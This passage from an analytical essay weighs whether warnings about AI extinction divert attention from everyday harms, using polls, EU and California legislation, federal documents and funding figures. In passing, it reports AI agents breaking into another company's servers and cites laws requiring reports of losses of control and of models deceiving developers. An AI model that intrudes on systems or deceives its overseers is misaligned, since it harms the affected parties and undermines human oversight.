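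Expert bias is another possibility, since people who earn a living from AI have reasons to think well of it. O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) looked for signs of this in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, comparing 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, most of whom already worked in computing, with 3,524 other American adults. The students rated AI's benefit to society 0.82 points higher on a five-point scale, but they rated the social benefit of software that recommends news and products 0.16 points lower. If professional interest explained their overall optimism, they should have favoured this software too, because it is a very profitable use of AI.

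That is some evidence against a simple explanation based on self-interest, but it's limited because only 12 per cent of the students worked directly in AI, and few of them would have gained personally from recommendation software. The students were also younger, richer, more often male and more liberal than the public, so training and employment weren't the only differences.

### Values as a source of attitudes

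The same American study tested whether broad values shape opinions of AI, as Douglas and Wildavsky's theory implies. In April and May 2021, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measured individualism, egalitarianism, general aversion to risk and distrust of technology. They then built a statistical model to predict attitudes to AI from these values and from age, income, politics and other characteristics.

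Adding the values to the model raised the share of variation it accounted for from 13 to 27 per cent for how much people expected to benefit from AI personally, and from 8 to 20 per cent for support for government regulation. Expecting to benefit made people much more willing to see AI used but had little bearing on whether they wanted rules for it. Advertising AI's usefulness might therefore win customers without weakening support for regulation.

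Egalitarians supported AI more than other people did, which contradicts the theory. Douglas and Wildavsky would expect them to distrust a technology that large companies control. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that some egalitarians saw automated decisions as a way around unfair human hierarchies. Part of the model's success may also be circular, because one statement used to measure distrust of technology, "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", is close to the attitude the researchers wanted to explain. The researchers also assumed that values cause opinions about AI, so their model can't prove it.

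The survey came before ChatGPT. In 2021 conservatives were more hesitant than liberals about the use of AI, but in June 2026, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans told Pew they were more concerned than excited. Deep values seldom reverse in five years, so something else must have changed which side was more worried. Party leaders and company heads are obvious candidates, and the reversal is better evidence for partisan cues than anything in the September polls.

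### Media, government and risk in China

*Where Risk Travels* (Yao and Xi, 2026) examines how noticing hallucinations, the false statements chatbots habitually make, might lead people to see AI as risky. Yao and Xi surveyed 811 users of generative AI in mainland China to examine two possible explanations. Noticing these errors could lead people to believe that the media exaggerate or that the government is handling AI badly, and either belief could make them see AI as risky.

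Only the media route was directly linked to higher perceived risk. Users on that route were also more inclined to share information, but neither route was linked to checking whether it was true. This pattern fits the social amplification of risk. The government route mattered only in combination with how much control people felt they had over their own behaviour.

The survey can't show whether the fear came first, since people who already fear AI may notice more of its mistakes and more of the coverage. People in China may also hesitate to criticise officials in a questionnaire, which would make government's influence on fear look weaker than it is. Everyone in the sample used generative AI, so the results don't cover people who had avoided it, perhaps because they feared it most.

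Frequent users of AI are sometimes more worried about it than people who never use it, although Slovic's work on unfamiliar dangers might lead one to expect the opposite. In a 2023 American survey, 63 per cent of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37 per cent of those who never used them (YouGov). The two groups were about equally concerned about nuclear weapons (70 and 69 per cent), so the frequent users were not more anxious about everything. They may have been more impressed by what AI could do, or have read more about it.

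### People whom pollsters rarely ask

Nearly all the repeated polling on AI risk covers American adults. *Perception Gaps* cites a survey by Kelley and colleagues (2021) of more than 10,000 people in eight countries. Worry was most common in richer countries, while people in developing countries such as Nigeria and India were more enthusiastic. The survey predates generative AI, so it is a poor guide to what Nigerians or Indians think in 2026.

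Polls of adults also leave out children and teenagers, although both campaigners and legislators cite harm to them. Online surveys miss many people with little internet access, even though an algorithm may assess their applications for benefits. A national sample of 1,500 will include very few people whom facial recognition software has misidentified or whose pictures somebody has turned into sexual deepfakes. Biased software may have rejected more people for jobs, but they usually don't know it, so they can't tell a pollster. Some everyday harms are hard to see, so opinion surveys miss them, as the news does.

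## Which harms reach law, research and public money

The claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from everyday harms is more plausible for institutions than for individuals. Institutions have fixed budgets and limited time, whereas people in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments remained concerned about everyday harms after seeing headlines about extinction. Institutions also leave better records. If such talk diverts them, they should pass laws against runaway AI while their laws against biased software are late, weak or missing.

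### The critics' version

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, research director of DAIR, and the linguist Emily Bender argue that AI laboratories publish poor research full of frightening terms and so "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They think regulators neglect people such as contractors who label disturbing material for low pay, employees who are cheated of wages through management software, and Black and Indigenous families subject to heavier policing.

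Hanna and Bender also thought the technology was too weak to be dangerous, and compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", after the fortune-telling toy. That view became hard to maintain once OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers, but Hanna and Bender's point about regulators does not depend on it.

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, describe a "visibility gap" between AI's real-world consequences and the speculative risks that governments discuss. They reviewed 167 papers on large general-purpose models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the natural world. They contrast this research with Britain's 2023 summit and a similar process in the G7 group of rich countries, which they say gave priority to speculative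 catastrophes.

Their review shows that academics had written a great deal about everyday harms by 2023, but it does not count what officials discussed. The size of that literature also suggests that talk of extinction had not stopped researchers from studying bias, whatever effect it had on governments.

### Testing each step of the argument

Swoboda and colleagues examine the four effects that critics attribute to talk of existential risk. For each, they ask whether it exists, whether such talk caused it, and whether it would take attention from everyday harms.

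| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it did | Not necessarily |
| Executives dominate policy debate and favour self-regulation | Partly. Academics and campaigners are prominent too | Unlikely. Executives already had money and power | It could |
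| Companies turn debate towards the future | Limited evidence | Unlikely | It could, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future systems | Recent laws suggest otherwise | Unlikely. California's governor vetoed such a bill | It could in principle |

They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", though they allow for some trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might spend its safety budget on cleaning training data, which would do little to stop a runaway system.

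The method is useful because critics must say which step they can prove, but Swoboda and colleagues' own evidence is thin in places. They say companies respond to present harms, citing Google's 2024 decision to take its Gemini image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures. They also say companies suppress talk of danger, citing a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers that restrictive agreements kept staff from alerting regulators. Two episodes can't establish how companies usually behave. Swoboda and colleagues also demand that critics prove causation, but offer little evidence for their own suggestion that talk of existential risk strengthens the case for regulating AI now.

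Much of the data Swoboda and co-authors use comes from a late 2023 analysis by someone who works in AI governance and is closer to people worried about extinction than to those who study present harms. One of Swoboda's co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper and the analysis share a point of view as well as evidence.

The 2023 analysis tested whether that spring's famous warnings about existential risk had drawn attention away from other AI harms. Google searches for prominent critics of AI companies mostly held steady or rose. In a statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches for existential risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The model controlled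 for general interest in AI but assumed that no other event had affected both kinds of search.

The author also found some evidence for the critics' claim of crowding out, since three of the four roundtables on risk at the Bletchley summit covered subjects related to existential risk. But the author gave more weight to Biden's executive order, which also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. The larger problem is that the author was writing only months after the warnings, and laws and budgets take years to change.

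### What legislators passed

Three more years of legislation allow a better test. The table lists some of the main EU and California measures and their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Main harm | People protected | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Social scoring, reading employees' emotions | Citizens, workers, pupils | Applied since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose duties | Catastrophic risk from the largest models; copyright infringement | The whole public; authors and artists | Applied since August 2025 |
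| EU AI Act: high-risk duties | Bias and errors in hiring, schools, border control and product safety | Job applicants, pupils, migrants, consumers | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU Digital Omnibus: "nudification" ban | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | Mostly women and children | Applied since 2 December 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Catastrophic risk | The whole public | Vetoed in September 2024 |
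| California SB 926 | Sexual deepfakes | People whose likeness others misuse | In force since January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | The whole public; whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Chatbots that encourage self-harm | Users, especially children | In force since January 2026 |

Legislators acted against sexual deepfakes and harm to children at least as readily as against catastrophic risk. The most notable measure, the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems, addresses biased decisions about ordinary people, the everyday harm that critics mention most often.

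Both sides cite SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for the most advanced models and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Bareis and colleagues cite it as evidence that fear of extinction had captured legislators' attention, because a legislative analysis described the bill's targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Swoboda and colleagues cite the veto as evidence that it had not. Both have a point, since the bill took up much of the legislature's time before it failed.

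Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it could burden California's AI companies and that it ignored smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous. Neither reason involved choosing between preventing catastrophe and preventing everyday harms. He signed several bills on deepfakes in the same month. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and within weeks he also signed SB 243, on companion chatbots. His decision to sign SB 53 weakens Swoboda and colleagues' use of the veto, but the two laws together support their view that a legislature can deal with both kinds of harm.

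### Why Europe postponed its rules on everyday uses

The European delay came in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026) reports that legislators published it nine days before the first large group of high-risk duties would have applied, and that it gave companies up to 16 more months to comply. The Commission proposed the original rules in April 2021, so by December 2027 a person rejected by biased hiring software will have waited 80 months for them to take effect.

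The Commission's 2021 proposal did not contain the general-purpose duties, which legislators added after ChatGPT appeared. The duties still began to apply in August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Rules aimed partly at catastrophe therefore took effect before rules on everyday harms that had been proposed earlier. On timing alone, this is the best evidence for the institutional distraction claim.

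According to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the new timetable would help ensure that technical standards were ready before companies had to follow the rules, and the wider aim was to make Europe more competitive. Neither reason concerns extinction. Companies need the standards to know, for example, what tests would show that hiring software is accurate enough. For general-purpose models, a code of practice was ready in July 2025, a few weeks before their duties applied.

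Lobbying is another possible explanation for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose duties, but the EU delayed only the high-risk ones. Their letter can help explain why the EU granted a delay, but it doesn't explain why the rules for the largest models stayed on schedule, which is better explained by the code being ready.

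A critic could reply that readiness also depends on priorities. If officials had put as much effort into standards for hiring software as into the code for large models, both might have been finished on time. Nobody has shown that the Commission moved people or money from the standards to the code, but changes to the code give the critics some support. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main risks that developers of the largest models would have to assess. The final list of specified risks drops discrimination but keeps catastrophic risks. It has four entries: biological and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

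Meanwhile, other rules on everyday harms took effect in August 2026. Chatbots must now tell users that they are not human, and people who publish deepfakes must label them, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). So the EU delayed the rules that were most expensive for the largest number of companies, rather than all rules on everyday harms.

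### The speed of a scandal

The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban on "nudification". The following month, users of X began using Grok to digitally undress people. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban directly to the worldwide outrage that followed. Negotiators agreed on the ban in May 2026, and it took effect in December, about 11 months after the scandal.

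The AI Act's new ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent. A company that breaks it risks a fine of €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). Michael McNamara, who helped steer the legislation through the European Parliament, said in the Parliament's press release *AI Act* that the apps harm "real people, overwhelmingly women".

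Hiring software and Grok both cause everyday harms, but the EU dealt with Grok about seven times as fast. Grok's victims could see the pictures and name the company responsible, and few businesses wanted to defend making them. Bias in hiring software is harder to see, and thousands of employers would have to pay to fix it. Visibility and cost explain the difference in speed better than competition from concerns about extinction, since both harms faced the same competition.

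Similarly, in the United States, Colorado postponed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2025, before it took effect, after companies complained about the burden. That December, President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws and criticised Colorado's by name. The order proposed replacing state laws with national rules, but exempted child-safety laws. Trump had already rejected warnings of catastrophe, so those warnings can hardly explain his opposition to rules on bias.

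### What federal documents mention

Anyone can pick individual laws to suit an argument. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) took a broader approach in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They examined 684 American federal documents about AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance, dated January 2020 to January 2026. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored how fully each document covered 24 types of risk. To score as good coverage of a risk, a document needed specific measures, usually at least a paragraph long.

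| Risk | Documents that mention it | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| Races between developers or states | 251 | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 62 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 2 |
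| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 |

Discrimination appeared in more than twice as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals, the risk at the centre of most extinction scenarios, and fraud appeared in more than four times as many. If concern about extinction had come to dominate federal policy, AI pursuing its own goals should have appeared more often than either.

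Some harms get little attention, as critics say. Only seven documents contained detailed measures on inequality and worse jobs, and only two had detailed measures on environmental harm. But such measures on runaway AI were just as rare, so runaway AI cannot have taken the place of these harms. The most common subjects were security weaknesses, inadequate regulation, unreliable systems and technological races. If anything drew attention away from workers and the environment, it was more likely national security and engineering than extinction.

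In these counts, a bill that died in committee carries as much weight as a major executive order. The researchers chose their AI model after comparing several with human reviewers on only six documents. They report only totals for the whole period, so readers cannot tell whether attention to discrimination fell when attention to catastrophe rose. The collection also mostly leaves out general laws, so everyday harms may have more legal protection than the table suggests. An employer that discriminates through software still breaks the Civil Rights Act of 1964, whereas no older law deals with an AI system that escapes its developer.

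Federal documents also don't always mention the sectors that experts consider most vulnerable. In a separate survey, 272 experts typically rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks, including fraud, but only 20 per cent of the federal documents that mention fraud also mention finance. Banks already face many general rules, which may explain part of the gap.

### Where public money went

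Governments seldom sort their AI budgets by type of harm, and any comparison of spending depends on which programmes it includes. This limits the use of what should be the clearest evidence of which harms a government prioritises, since money spent on addressing one harm cannot be spent on another.

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that later became the AI Safety Institute. That October it offered companies up to £400,000 for ways to reduce bias in AI systems. A critic could truthfully say that safety got 250 times as much money as bias. But in June the government had also announced £31 million for research on responsible AI, a field that includes fairness. With that included, the ratio is

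100 ÷ (31 + 0.4) ≈ 3.2.

Even this figure is rough, because the taskforce was originally meant partly to help Britain build its own AI, and the institute later studied bias and misuse as well as loss of control. The government announced the £100 million a month before the one-sentence statement on extinction, so the statement cannot have caused the funding.

American figures are smaller and suggest the opposite. From 2019 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's academic research, and Amazon together committed $20 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. In 2023 the foundation announced $10.9 million for research on safe AI systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Congress gave the new American safety institute $10 million in 2024. These programmes ran in different years and had different aims, so they cannot show a trend, but they do not suggest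 that safety research took money from fairness research.

The clearest loss for research on everyday harms had a different cause, a change in the National Science Foundation's priorities under the Trump administration. In April 2025 the foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation because they no longer matched those priorities. Researchers who study biased software or false information had good reason to fear for their funding, but the threat came from officials who were also hostile to warnings about extinction.

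A proper test would follow one agency's budget for several years and record which projects it funded and which it rejected. If applications on bias began to fail when applications on catastrophic risk began to succeed, and the quality of the applications had not changed, that would be good evidence of displacement.

### The research on existential risk

Critics also doubt whether research on existential risk is good enough to influence policy. Bareis and colleagues searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records, or 188 without duplicates. After reading the abstracts, they kept 110 papers for closer assessment, and 81 of those fit their criteria. At least two of the three researchers read each paper.

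Bareis and colleagues found bold predictions with little support. Many papers described AI as a rival to humans and judged its progress by games and tests. A considerable share assumed that AI would become conscious or gain something like its own will, often without explaining how. Papers also commonly gave probabilities. One author put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 per cent, and another argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues think such numbers give guesses an "aura of perceived objectivity" and lead policymakers to see their authors as experts.

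Almost none of the papers considered what an AI system would need in the real world, such as chips, electricity, investors and political support. One exception, by the philosopher David Thorstad, argued that resource shortages and the laws of physics would slow any rapid growth in machine intelligence. Bareis and colleagues conclude that most of these futures are "wishful worries" that should not take priority in policy. They borrow the phrase from a writer who used it for problems that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present.

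The criticism of individual papers is persuasive, but the conclusion about policy goes too far, because a weak argument for a danger is not evidence that the danger is small. The review also covers only work listed in the two databases, while much technical research on AI safety appears first as preprints or in reports by laboratories and institutes. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses publications and perhaps whole points of view, including critics who publish elsewhere. Their search also predates the incidents of 2026, when AI systems did some things that had been only hypothetical in the papers.

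The review also does not show that existential risk dominates research. Bareis and colleagues found 81 papers that fit their criteria, while Domínguez Hernández and colleagues found 167 on the harms of large models alone. The two groups used different searches and dates, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they make it hard to argue that scholars had abandoned everyday harms to study extinction.

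Bareis and colleagues write that resources spent on one future "inevitably" come from another future or from a present problem. They assume that spending on one kind of AI risk reduces spending on the other, but they do not test this.

### Whether a shift in attention would be wrong

Even if an investigator proved that governments had moved money from AI bias to catastrophic risk, critics would still need to show that the move was a mistake. The philosopher Huw Price, a former director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, addresses this question in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), his reply to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

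Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its rockets, and managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while engineers thought the actual chance was nearer 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a stricter limit, about the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly 1 in 10 million flights.

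The principle is sound, but it becomes unworkable if officials apply it mechanically. The managers' figure implies 7 ÷ 100,000 = 0.00007 expected deaths per launch. To keep the expected loss that low with eight billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster would have to be below

0.00007 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 114 trillion.

Nobody could demonstrate that for any technology. Price addresses the objection that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could justify forbidding almost everything, replying that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. His principle gives governments a reason to investigate catastrophe, but not a way to decide how much to spend on it. He wants institutions to deal with both short-term and long-term risks, and calls the quarrel between the two camps an unnecessary distraction.

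### People missing from the decisions

An official weighing the two kinds of harm will hear from some groups much more than from others. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that the communities AI harms most have the least say in how companies design it and how governments regulate it. In their example, a company discovers racial bias in its hiring software. Campaigners see a violation of applicants' rights, but the company may see mainly a threat to its reputation. If officials consult only the company, they may write a rule that protects its reputation.

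Expert surveys don't fill this gap. The 272 experts whose ratings Hung and colleagues used could judge how vulnerable an industry was, but that is no substitute for asking warehouse workers or benefit claimants what had happened to them. Workers are also poorly represented in policy. Working conditions seldom appear in the federal documents, and the EU's rules on AI in employment are among those it postponed. Data labellers are even harder to protect because many are contractors, often in a different country from the company that uses their labour.

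*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compares rules for general-purpose AI in four areas, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. Only the EU has binding general AI law in all four. Kenya has measures in every area, but none are legally binding. Nigeria and Chile have only proposals, and South Africa has nothing. These four countries have hardly any rules on general-purpose AI, so catastrophic risks have not displaced everyday harms in their regulation of it.

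In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) warn that poorer countries could become a "legislative periphery" that imports both its AI and its AI rules. They fear two kinds of injustice. One is cultural imposition, as when chatbots designed abroad bring foreign expectations about women into African communities. The other is what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls "hermeneutical injustice", in which people cannot make others understand a harm because the shared vocabulary leaves out their experience. For example, a user's serious complaint about a chatbot might fit none of the categories on an official form written for Europeans.

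They want the United Nations to broker agreement on which harms matter and on common standards, while leaving room for local differences. They argue from principle and do not measure how often poorer countries are excluded. But their argument raises a problem for both sides of the distraction debate, because people in rich countries wrote most of the warnings about extinction and most of the best-known lists of everyday harms.

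### Rules that cover both kinds of harm

Some researchers think the division does damage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Bias, privacy and misinformation would then belong to AI safety as much as weapons and runaway systems do. They argue that a field's boundaries affect who gets funding and whom governments treat as experts, so a narrow definition can exclude people who study everyday harms even if nobody intends it to. A wider definition would include those people, though officials would still have to decide how to divide the budget.

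Some measures work against several dangers at once, so they don't require choosing between them. Outside audits can check a model for bias and for the ability to help someone build a weapon. Whistleblower protections help employees who discover either problem. Mandatory incident reporting lets regulators notice when many small failures have the same cause, and gives them early warning of a large failure.

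How well a reporting rule serves both purposes depends on how it defines an incident. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must report serious incidents, which include deaths, major disruption to infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A developer could therefore have to report its model's role in employers unlawfully rejecting women, as well as its role in a cyberattack on a power station.

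California's SB 53 is narrower. It defines catastrophic risk as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such risks, along with certain thefts of models, losses of control and cases in which a model deceives its developer. They would not have to report software that wrongly rejected 20,000 job applicants one at a time. Legislators could extend the reporting duty to such cases without weakening the protection against catastrophe, but companies would have many more incidents to report and so a stronger reason to lobby against the change.
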